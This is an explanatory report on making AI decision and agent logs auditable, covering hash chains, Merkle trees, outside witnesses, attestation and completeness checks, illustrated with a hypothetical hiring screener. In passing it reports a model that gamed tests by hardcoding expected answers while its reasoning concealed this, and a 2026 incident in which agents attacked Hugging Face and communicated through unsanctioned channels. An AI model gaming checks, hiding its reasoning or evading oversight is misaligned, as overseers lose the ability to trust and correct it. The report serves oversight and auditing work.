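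Delegation, where one agent passes part of a task to another, makes actions harder to trace. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), ordinary logs may record every action correctly and still not show which actions belonged to the same task, because agents change their plans, work in parallel and start helper agents. If the agent processes 50 applications at once, timestamps alone may not show which licence search concerned which applicant.

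The usual remedy is to put shared identifiers in every entry. The sample audit entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the step that made the request. It also records the calling agent, the receiving agent, the permissions and the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifiers should distinguish individual copies of an agent, since several identical copies may be running when one makes a mistake.

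In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report encountering this problem when they deployed agents to check the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. The logs included the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace the calls to the decisions they had influenced. The team then required a case number on every tool call, which meant changing the interface of each tool. An outdated policy document had also led the agents to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them, so the system now records which version of a policy each decision used. The paper covers one deployment and was written by the people who built it, but it is useful evidence because internal audit, rather than simulated attacks, revealed these failures.

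Another difficulty arises when the logs belong to several companies. The employer's log may show that its agent asked for confirmation of a past job and received the answer "not confirmed". Only the other company's log can show which records its agent searched. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which two organisations disagree about whether a delegated action was authorised. To settle it, a neutral third party needs a record of who asked whom and who approved what, and must be able to check that record without trusting either organisation.

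The AI Act offers limited help with this. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reads the Act as treating a chain of several services and a model as one AI system with one provider and one deployer, and as letting a regulator demand logs from the provider only to the extent that the provider controls them. Before the agent goes live, the employer should therefore have a contract that requires the other company to use the employer's case number, state its time zone, identify the version of its own software, and supply matching entries on request. For the employer's own log, Punzi and colleagues suggest checking that it captures each request to an outside AI component and the output returned.

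### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not reflect what produced the output, so it may be unreliable evidence, even though logging it would record a plain-English explanation of every rejection.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports an experiment in which four versions of a model received the same faulty program and passed the visible tests by inserting a table of expected answers. Three of them, trained with methods meant to make reasoning more faithful, described the table in their reasoning. The ordinary version wrote only general remarks about unusual inputs and never mentioned the test values, so someone reading its reasoning would not have known that it had used a shortcut.

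*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. The models often settled on an answer internally at a different point from when it appeared in their reasoning. Most often, when the two differed, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing. The models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), so the pattern may differ in the largest ones.

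Monitors may still catch real problems by reading recorded reasoning, even if nobody has shown that it reflects the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore calls for separate evidence that the reasoning reflects the computation and that reading it helps monitors catch problems. For example, the employer should investigate if the agent's reasoning mentions an applicant's nationality, but nationality may have affected the result even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

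A better check is to change something and run the system again. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes altering a reasoning step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. Similarly, an auditor can change only the nationality in an application and compare the scores, ideally over many applications and repeated runs. The auditor needs the exact input and system version to do this, so those fields are more valuable than the model's explanation. The employer should store the model's reasoning as one of its outputs, separate from the reasons recruiters give for their own decisions.

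### Full logging, sampling and event-triggered logging

Full logging records every event. Sampling records a random share of events, and event-triggered logging records only those that meet a set condition, such as a failed check. Logging costs money and can slow a system down, as noted in the international draft, so sampling and event-triggered logging are attractive alternatives to full logging.

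Sampling works badly for the screening program. Suppose the employer logs 1% of applications, or 700 a week, and one group makes up 5% of applicants. The sample will contain about 35 members of that group each week, so the employer will need more than 14 weeks to reach its minimum of 500. By then the program will have scored about a million applications. A rejected applicant who complains also has only a 1% chance of appearing in the log. Driouich and colleagues count logging by sampling alone as a compliance gap under the AI Act.

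Event-triggered logging captures rare problems without storing much data, but only those that somebody anticipated. It also leaves out the cases needed for comparison. For example, a log of rejections might show that a program turned down 400 people from one region, but not whether 450 or 4,000 had applied.

Logging every score is affordable here. If each entry takes two kilobytes, 10,000 entries a day come to about seven gigabytes a year, which would fit on a memory stick. Full logging is harder to justify for a system that processes continuous video, or for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per task. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the most expensive agent log entries to store and search are the links showing where information came from and which later actions depended on it.

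A sensible compromise is to record a short entry for every score, tool call and monitoring step, but keep bulky material, such as full prompts and recorded reasoning, only for a random sample and for every case under review. The Monday comparison may raise an alert about a week-old application, and the employer can't recover material it has deleted. So it should keep all the bulky material until the comparison and any review are over, and then delete what falls outside the sample and the reviewed cases only if retention rules allow.

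The more the employer logs, the more personal data it holds. The weekly comparison requires data on which group each applicant belongs to, and this data is often sensitive. The employer can keep it in a separate store with tighter access controls and put only a reference in the log.

The list of events will also need revision, because developers often learn what they should have logged only after a system is running. Both CEN-CENELEC and AESIA call for repeated reassessment. The employer should date each change to the list and keep the old versions. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no job types in the March entries can't tell whether the program wasn't recording them yet or somebody removed them later.

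## Making later changes to the record detectable

The employer's log now holds the right entries, but it is stored on the employer's computers. Suppose the comparison on 16 March gave one group an impact ratio of 0.75. In June an applicant complains, and someone with access to the log changes 0.75 to 0.85 and deletes the alert. An auditor who reads the file in July sees nothing unusual in the entries for that day.

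A tamper-evident log would let the auditor detect later changes, though it might not prevent them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging but not tamper evidence, so an ordinary editable file could satisfy it. The draft international standard's rules on access and backups, as summarised by VDE, make tampering harder but may not expose tampering by someone who has permission to write to the log. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), which presents a design for controlling AI agents, argues that the decisive property for Article 12 is whether outsiders can check that the log is complete and intact. This is a sensible aim, but it goes beyond the article's wording.

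### How hashes expose an edited entry

A hash function turns any piece of data into a fixed-length code called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash.

Storing a hash beside each entry achieves little, because whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too. A hash chain links the entries together. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, and the software computes the entry's own hash from everything in it, including that link. Here are three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

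| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 6,129: score 74 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Application 6,130: score 61 | 7c1e | a90b |
| 3 | Application 6,131: score 88 | a90b | 3f52 |

If someone changes the score of 61 to 81, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, d417. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, a90b, so the two no longer match. The person could put d417 into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3, which then doesn't match the one stored in entry 4. To hide the edit, they would have to redo every later entry.

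*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes a software library for such logs, explains how other changes can be detected. After a deletion or a swap, an entry's link no longer matches the entry before it. A forged entry can link correctly to the entry before it, but the link in the next genuine entry will not match the forged one. The software detected all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and swaps that Nakrani made. This follows from the way the chain works, so the test mainly confirms that the program has no obvious bugs.

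Changes to the last entry can go undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports testing edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and a hash chain alone missed only the changes to the final event. Someone could also delete the last week of a log, leaving a shorter chain with no break.

A more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the storage can rebuild the whole chain, as Nakrani acknowledges. At 10,000 decisions a day, six months of the employer's log comes to about 1.83 million records. At the speeds Nakrani measured, someone could alter the first record and recompute the rest in roughly a minute, and the rebuilt chain would pass every check.

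### Checking one entry without reading the whole log

To check a simple chain, the auditor needs every entry in it. Nakrani's software would verify 1.83 million entries in about 22 seconds, but the employer would have to hand over all of them even if the auditor wanted to check only one.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the log has eight entries. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The final hash is the root, and a change to any entry changes it. To check entry 3, the auditor needs that entry and three hashes from the employer:

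1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. The auditor combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. The auditor combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root that the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log when the software computed that root. The other seven entries stay private.

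Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty hashes are enough for about 1.05 million entries and 21 for about 2.10 million, so the employer needs at most 21 to prove that one record belongs to its six-month log. At 32 bytes each, 21 hashes take up 672 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of plain text.

Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashes can still leak information when the data behind them is easy to guess. An auditor who knew everything in entry 4 except the score could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. The employer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

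The same tree can show that nobody changed old entries as the log grew. *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for public logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. An auditor who kept the root of the first four needs only the hash covering the last three. If the old root and that hash combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. For the employer's six-month log, a proof of this kind would need at most 22 hashes, whichever earlier root the auditor had kept.

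### Why the root needs a signature and an outside witness

These proofs are only as reliable as the root the auditor compares them with. If the employer supplies the root on the day of the audit, it can alter the March entries first, build a new tree and hand over the new root.

The employer should therefore sign each root and promptly send it to a witness, an outside party that stores the root and the time it arrived. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. It stops the employer from later claiming that the witness made up the root. The auditor must get the public key from a separate source, because a forger could sign with a different key and put the matching public key beside the signature. Beshane's verification software never accepts a key merely because it arrived with the signature.

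Once the witness holds the March roots, the employer can't hide changes by rebuilding the log in June. The altered entries produce a different root, and the employer can't change the witness's copy.

Without a witness, the employer could also mount a split-view attack by keeping two versions of the log and showing them to different people. For example, the auditor might receive a version that gives the ratio on 16 March as 0.85, while the provider receives the original. Both versions have intact chains and valid trees, so neither recipient can detect the attack alone. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade their checks in this way, which is why they treat each log as a trusted third party. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, chains and Merkle trees detected none of the ten split histories, while comparison with externally stored roots detected all ten.

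A witness helps against split views only if everyone can compare their version with the same root. *Fortress* (2026) describes two usual ways to achieve this. Either the operator publishes its roots on a trusted board that all users can read, or users compare what they have received with one another. Comparison between users is better suited to a messaging app, where people already have contacts, than to recruitment, where applicants rarely know each other.

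If the employer chooses a timestamping service as its witness, the service certifies that a root existed at a certain time, but the employer could have it stamp two different roots for the same day and show only the convenient one. The witness should therefore number the roots, accept only one for each period, and let the auditor and regulator read the full list. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a design for hardware tests, uses a second party's signature to prevent split views. This works unless the signers collude, so a subsidiary of the employer would make a poor witness.

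*Agent Flight Recorder* compares several possible witnesses. It favours a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. If they agreed on an auditor in advance, it suggests that a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The employer is in that position, since it knows which auditor and regulator will examine its records. Racioppi proposes "qualified" timestamps, which come from providers recognised under EU law and carry a legal presumption of integrity. These timestamps could be useful in court, as long as somebody also keeps the full list of roots.

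### How long an entry can still be changed

The employer can still alter an entry undetected until it lodges a root that covers that entry. If it lodges a root every midnight, someone can change Monday's 05:40 comparison at any time until midnight, and that night's root will then cover the false version.

The table shows how the interval affects the employer, assuming that applications arrive evenly through the day. The costs are based on the projection in *Agent Flight Recorder* that putting 1,000 roots on a public blockchain would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These figures are rough because blockchain fees vary a great deal.

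| Interval between roots | Scores that someone could still change | Roots in six months | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Up to 70,000 | 26 | $0.06 | $179 |
| One day | Up to 10,000 | 183 | $0.42 | $1,260 |
| One hour | About 420 | 4,392 | $10 | $30,200 |
| One minute | About 7 | 263,520 | $605 | $1.8 million |

The cost depends on the number of roots, not the number of records, because each root is 32 bytes however many entries it covers. Hourly roots seem reasonable for the screening program. The employer should also lodge a root immediately after every weekly comparison and every decision on an alert, since somebody would have most reason to change those entries.

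An employer that wanted more time could lodge a root late. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists this as a limitation and notes that someone has to watch for missing roots. The witness should tell the auditor when an expected root has not arrived, even if the employer blames a network fault.

### How Certificate Transparency made website certificates checkable

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list website certificates, has used these methods on a very large scale. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, each of which links a web address to a cryptographic key so that a browser can tell whether it has reached the real site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025),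 this attack led to the creation of Certificate Transparency.

A certificate authority sends each planned certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours, as the Certificate Transparency project's guide explains. The authority puts the promises into the certificate, and browsers check for them. Monitors read the logs and alert website owners to certificates they may not have requested.

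The cryptography would have achieved little without support from other people and companies. Browser makers had the most leverage, because a certificate authority can't sell certificates that browsers reject. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce logging. The published policies require promises from at least two logs, so an authority that wanted to hide a certificate would need more than one log to cooperate. The browsers trust only seven or eight log operators. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, nearly every authority now adds the promises automatically, so website owners rarely have to do anything. Anyone can run a monitor, and improper certificates found in the logs provided evidence against the authority Symantec.

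A log can still sign a promise to add a certificate and then never add it, which leaves monitors nothing to find. Browsers could ask the log for proof that it contains the certificate, but that would reveal which sites their users visit, and none of the browsers Treitz examined does so. Treitz's formal analysis shows that the basic system identifies the guilty parties only if the log is honest. Chrome's auditing scheme removes that assumption. Users who opt in send some of the promises they receive to a monitor run by Google, which checks whether the logs added the certificates. Comparing roots between users does not remove the assumption, because if a certificate is missing from every copy of the log, all users see the same root.

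Monitoring can fail even when the log works, as happened at Cloudflare. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells alerts based on them, yet it learned of the problem only from outsiders in September 2025, after mishandling two earlier reports. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many to review. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It has since stopped sending alerts for routine certificates that it manages itself, according to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

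The discovery was also partly luck. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina CA could have left its certificates out of the logs and they would have worked just as well with that software.

An employer can use the same trees and signed roots, but the rest of the arrangement is harder to reproduce because the employer can't publish applicants' records for anyone to inspect. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of conversations with language models, rejects a single public log partly for this reason. The employer could instead publish just the roots and let the auditor examine the entries in confidence, but then far fewer people would be checking the entries.

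Recruitment also has no equivalent of the browser. The employer could program its email system to hold back any rejection that lacks a signed receipt from the log, which would at least catch accidental omissions. But the employer controls the email system and could switch that rule off, whereas a certificate authority has no control over Chrome. A regulator could create some of the missing pressure to log decisions by treating any unlogged decision as a breach in itself.

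### Costs and failures in systems for AI decisions and agents

Several designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI. The table compares measurements from three of them. Because the measurements come from different machines and workloads, only the large differences mean much.

| System | Protection | Time per record | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave*, by Nakrani | Hash chain | 22 microseconds | None yet |
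| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Hash chain, Merkle trees and signed roots | 48 microseconds | Public blockchain |
| Beshane's prototype, without waiting for the disk | Signed receipts, with Merkle trees built separately | 142 microseconds | None |
| Beshane's prototype, waiting for the disk | The same | 16,000 microseconds | None |

Hashing the screening program's 10,000 daily entries would take about a fifth of a second, at 22 microseconds each. Beshane's prototype built and signed a Merkle tree of 100,000 records, equal to ten days of applications, in 97 milliseconds. Storage needs are modest. The full *Agent Flight Recorder* system uses 512 bytes per event, against 272 for a plain log, and much of the increase comes from recording more structured information. The system's main tests used artificial workloads, although a small set of real agent records showed a similar pattern.

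The delay in saving a record comes from waiting for the disk. The computer usually holds a record in temporary memory before writing it to permanent storage. If the screening program sends a rejection and the power fails during that interval, the applicant has a decision that is missing from the log. A program can avoid this by waiting until the storage system reports that the write is complete before confirming that the record is safe. Beshane's prototype can confirm either before or after the write is complete, and each signed receipt records which option applied.

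The prototype handled about 27,200 requests a second without waiting, but only about 240 when it waited for every record. Running more requests in parallel did not help, because records have to enter the log in order, one at a time. This would limit a company whose agents make thousands of tool calls a second. The employer has little reason not to wait, since it receives an application every nine seconds on average and could save a whole day's records this way in under a minute.

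Designs also differ in what happens when saving fails. Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. To protect against shortened logs, *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, keeps the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file. If it can't write to that file, it notes the failure and continues. This keeps the agent running but weakens the protection when something has gone wrong. The file is also on the same machine as the log, so an administrator could change both. The paper states that the file is no substitute for a remote witness.

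Nakrani's *AuditWeave* and Beshane's prototype also lack a witness. Nakrani leaves outside publication of the latest hash to future work. Beshane acknowledges that a dishonest signer could keep two histories, and that somebody could replace the entire log with an older valid copy. Racioppi's *Mandato* includes outside timestamps in its design, but the paper describes a system still under construction and offers a plan for measuring it, with no performance results. A buyer who hears that a product has a "tamper-evident" log should ask where the roots are sent and who outside the company can read them.

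Buyers should also ask for the measurements to be repeated. Beshane's published paper on an earlier version of the prototype gave performance figures that the released software did not reproduce. The new paper discloses this, removes a cryptographic component that served no useful purpose, and reports slower but testable results.

### False entries in an intact log

A hash does not show whether an entry was correct when the software wrote it. If a bug had made the comparison software record 0.85 on 16 March when the real ratio was 0.75, the hash chain would still verify and the root would still match the witness's copy. The auditor would have proof only that the wrong number had not been changed since it was recorded.

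In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects records that were false when written. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a program that runs a coding agent, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 widely available frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log designed only for adding entries, but in each case the framework itself was the only writer.

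## Checking that the record is complete and matches what ran

Hash chains and witnesses protect only the entries that exist. If the screening program rejects an applicant and no software records the rejection, the log still passes every check for tampering. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the log contains every event it should. The auditor also needs evidence that each entry came from the program it names, because an entry that names program 3.3 could have come from program 3.1 or been typed by a person.

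### Building a log in which omissions show

The best place to record events is a point that all traffic has to pass. Racioppi's design puts a proxy, a program that relays messages, between an AI agent and the outside services it uses. The services accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. Racioppi calls this coverage "architectural rather than contractual" because it depends on how the network is built, not on a promise to log everything. The employer could similarly put a gateway in front of the screening program, have it log each application before passing it on, and set the program to refuse applications from anywhere else.

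This covers only what reaches the gateway. If applications for warehouse jobs arrive through a separate form and go to a different program, the gateway has no record of them. Racioppi concedes that the operator can also suppress an entry before the next root goes to the witness. The design's test plan is still worth copying. It compares the calls that outside services received with the entries in the log while testers restart the proxy and shut down parts of it. The target is a 100% match, and any gap counts as a defect.

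Sequence numbers reveal missing log entries. The recruitment inbox numbers each application in order as it arrives, and the log copies the number. If the entries jump from 6,129 to 6,131, application 6,130 is missing from the log. The inbox has to assign the numbers because logging software that assigned its own would not use up a number for an application it missed. If logging stops at application 9,700, the sequence shows no gap, so the inbox should also send the day's final number to the witness.

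An hour without log entries on a public holiday could mean that nobody applied or that the logging had failed. An auditor can tell which if the software writes a "still running" entry every minute, whether or not anything else happens. About seven applications could still go unlogged before a missing entry revealed the failure.

These entries should also show what is running. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) mentions a guardrail package, software that blocks unwanted inputs or outputs, that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. That package could still have produced a "still running" entry every minute. The employer's entries should therefore include the software version, the number of rules loaded, the current alert threshold and the number of applications received so far.

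### Reconciling the log with someone else's count

All of these records are still the employer's own. Suppose the provider runs the screening program on its servers and charges the employer for each call. For Wednesday 15 April, the billing record shows 10,000 calls and the employer's log contains 9,940 scores. The log is intact and the witness holds its root, but 60 calls are unexplained. The auditor should take these steps:

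1. **Check that both records count the same thing.** The two companies may use different time zones, or the provider may charge for tests and repeated attempts. If 60 calls timed out and the employer sent those applications again, 9,940 applications would produce 10,000 billed calls, and nothing would be missing.
2. **Match the records one by one.** The difference of 60 is a net figure. There might be 75 billed calls with no log entry and 15 log entries with no billed call. Those 15 need an explanation too, since a score that the provider never charged for may not have come from its program.
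3. **Look for a pattern.** At the average rate, 60 applications arrive in about nine minutes, so 60 consecutive missing calls suggest a short outage. If they are scattered through the day but all concern one type of job, a faulty filter or a deliberate choice is more likely.
4. **Find out what happened to the applicants.** The provider's copies of the calls and the employer's sent mail should show who received a rejection. The employer can then add the missing entries, marked as late and with the date on which it added them.
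5. **Work out whether the gap could change a conclusion.** Sixty calls are 0.6% of the day's total and less than 0.1% of the week's, but they may still matter.

Suppose one group has 500 applicants in that week's log, and the program shortlisted 82 of them, or 16.4%. The rate for the most-selected group is 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.82 and there is no alert. If all 60 missing applicants belonged to the first group and the program rejected every one, the group's true rate was 82 out of 560, or 14.6%, and the ratio was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.80. If the auditor can't recover the missing calls, they should not assume that the 60 applicants resemble the rest, and should find that the employer has not shown that it met its weekly claim.

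The provider's bill is a good second count of calls because the provider loses money on any call it leaves out. But the bill doesn't cover applications that the employer never sent to the program. To detect those, the auditor needs a count of applications from the inbox or, better, from an outside email service that sends each applicant a confirmation.

The counts also need separate sources. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a checker reading records through the same connection as the system it checks is affected by the same connection faults. If the provider calculated its bills from the employer's log, the two would agree even on days when the logging failed.

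### Declaring what a record covers

A log with no missing entries can still mislead, because an entry may cover only part of what it appears to describe. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise the problem as "Integrity is not coverage". Their evidence comes from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure. In October 2026 Hillier reported on a register of 3,413 public web addresses, which Certisyn had observed 4,734 times in total.

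Certisyn's software stopped reading any page at 8,388,608 bytes. Seventy-four addresses returned exactly that amount. For eight more, the software cut off compressed data at the limit, and the data then expanded beyond it. Hillier excluded all 82 addresses, 2.4% of the register, because the software might have read only part of each page. A hash of the first part of a page can be correct, signed and witnessed, but it won't change if someone rewrites the rest.

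Hillier also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations. Of these, 294 had the same length as before, so checking length alone would have missed nearly 99% of the changes. Similarly, an auditor who only counts log entries could find missing entries but not altered ones. Changing a score from 61 to 81, for example, would change the file's hash but not its size or number of entries.

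The percentages come from a company's measurements of its own register and describe web pages, so they do not show how often AI logs have these faults. But AI logs could easily have them too. If a log kept only the first 8,000 characters of each response from an AI agent, the hash of each saved portion would be valid, but the log would contain no evidence of what came after it.

The remedy, which Hillier proposed and Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted, is a scope declaration, a statement attached to a record of what it covers, what it leaves out and why. It has three fields. For the comparison on Monday 20 April, the employer might write:

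| Field | Scope declaration for the weekly comparison |
|---|---|
| **Whether the observation finished** | Yes, at 05:40 |
| **Population** | 70,000 applications received from 13 to 19 April, according to the inbox |
| **Exclusions and reasons** | 140 files that the program could not read; 60 billed calls with no log entry, under investigation |

The auditor can check the arithmetic. The comparison should contain 69,800 scores. If it contains only 66,000, then 3,800 applications are missing without explanation. The population figure should come from a count made outside the logging software, because otherwise the employer could omit the same applications from both the declaration and the log.

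Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, a record without a declaration can support conclusions only about what it captured, however well protected it is. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from their grades for how independent an audit and its evidence are, because someone can tamper with a complete record and a partial one can be genuine.

### How METR handled an incomplete record

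METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how investigators can estimate what is missing from their evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

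The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. To estimate how much the transcripts covered, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. But most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so the data contained only a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board.

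METR attributed the gaps partly to resets of the agents' containers, the separate computing environments in which they ran. An unknown share of transcripts also ended early. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Some messages also went through other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the same internal software. That figure was consistent with METR's understanding, but METR did not investigate it carefully.

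The gaps weakened METR's negative conclusions most. A message in the record is good evidence that an agent sent it, but agents may also have sent messages that the record lacks. METR could not rule out that other models had contributed a small part of the activity, or that agents had edited or deleted records. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, a week after the period under study, which left time for changes.

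OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out agents that did nothing suspicious. Investigators can use such a set to learn how an attack worked, but not how common the behaviour was. After METR pointed out limits to the set's completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, some of them already in the first set. These were a much better basis for the investigation, though they still excluded agents that had used only other channels.

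Gaps can also arise during analysis. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents do much of the reading. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. An auditor who uses software to read a log should therefore compare the number of entries the software processed with the number in the log.

The employer's auditor could use METR's sampling method by drawing 100 rejection emails and looking for each one in the log. If 90 turn up, the log probably contains between 83% and 94% of all rejections. Even if all 100 turn up, as many as 3% of rejections could be missing, or about 240 a day. Matching every record is therefore better wherever software can do it, and sampling is more useful when a person has to make each comparison.

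### How attestation ties a log to particular software

A complete log can still name the wrong software. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of which software is running on it. It relies on an enclave, an isolated part of the computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to tie the result of a safety test to the exact model and test code. Applied to the screening program, the method works like this:

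1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The chip computes hashes, called measurements, of its own firmware and of that image.
2. The software inside the enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one there. The chip signs a statement containing the measurements and the public key.
3. The auditor checks the chip's signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the measurements with those of an image that the auditor has examined.
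4. The provider sends program 3.3 and settings 118 to the enclave in encrypted form, and the employer sends comparison software 1.4. The enclave computes a hash of each as it loads.
5. For every score, the enclave signs an entry containing those hashes, a hash of the application and the score itself. It does the same for every weekly comparison.

If the provider swaps in program 3.1, the entries contain a different hash. The method also helps with the false entries that Dai and colleagues produced by altering the logging software. Altered software has different measurements, so the auditor would notice the change at step 3. However, the auditor would not notice a bug in the approved version, because the software's measurements would still match the approved ones.

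Hashing the settings and rules at step 4 is essential because measurements of the starting image do not cover files the software loads later. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that attesting the guardrail package that had lost most of its rules would not by itself have revealed the loss.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to a monitor. A program in an enclave contains a published guardrail and its configuration, and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. Each response comes with a signed statement that includes a hash of the response and, if needed, of the input. The user can confirm that the published guardrail handled that response, while the developer keeps the agent private.

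Attestation does not show that the record is complete. If the provider scored 60 applications on an ordinary server, the enclave would have no record of them, and its 9,940 entries would all verify. The auditor would still need the bill or the inbox count. The enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used also have no permanent storage, so an enclave could lose the latest entry number when it restarts, and the witness should keep that number.

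The cost of using an enclave depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. They say in their summary that this cost 2.2 times as much as using the same processors without an enclave, and 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. But their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of 48. Ordinary processors without an enclave are the ones that cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The researchers expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but left that for later work.

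An outsider who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. They suggest running the same audit on different manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to trust, but a break in any one of them could leak the model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the stated protection of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks matter most when the audited company has the machine in its own building.

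Even so, attestation is the most practical of the hardware and cryptographic methods for large models today. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes related work with the security firm Pattern Labs to make customers' data readable only on servers that have passed attestation.

### Repeating a sample of the computations

Without special hardware, the auditor can rerun a sample of logged applications on the version named in the log and compare the scores. Repeating 1% of the calls adds about 1% to the computing bill. The auditor needs the exact inputs and settings, and either the program itself or supervised access to it. The employer must lodge the day's root with the witness before the auditor draws the sample, because otherwise somebody could correct the chosen entries before the check.

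Sampling is good at catching widespread substitution. If the provider had used a cheaper model for one application in ten, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of them. If it had used the cheaper model for only 60 of the day's 10,000 applications, a sample of 100 would have about a 45% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would need a sample of about 500 for a 95% chance. The auditor could still miss the substitution if the cheaper model gave the same score as the model it replaced.

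Language models are also difficult to check because even an honest rerun may give a different answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that results vary with the software that performs the arithmetic, the number of requests it processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. These differences are tiny, but if one changes a single word, every later word can change too.

One response is to accept small differences. TOPLOC, a method that Solberg describes, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values and tolerates slight variation. The checker needs a copy of the model, and the result is statistical. For the screening program, the auditor could accept scores within two points of the original, but a substitute model whose scores usually stay within that range would pass too.

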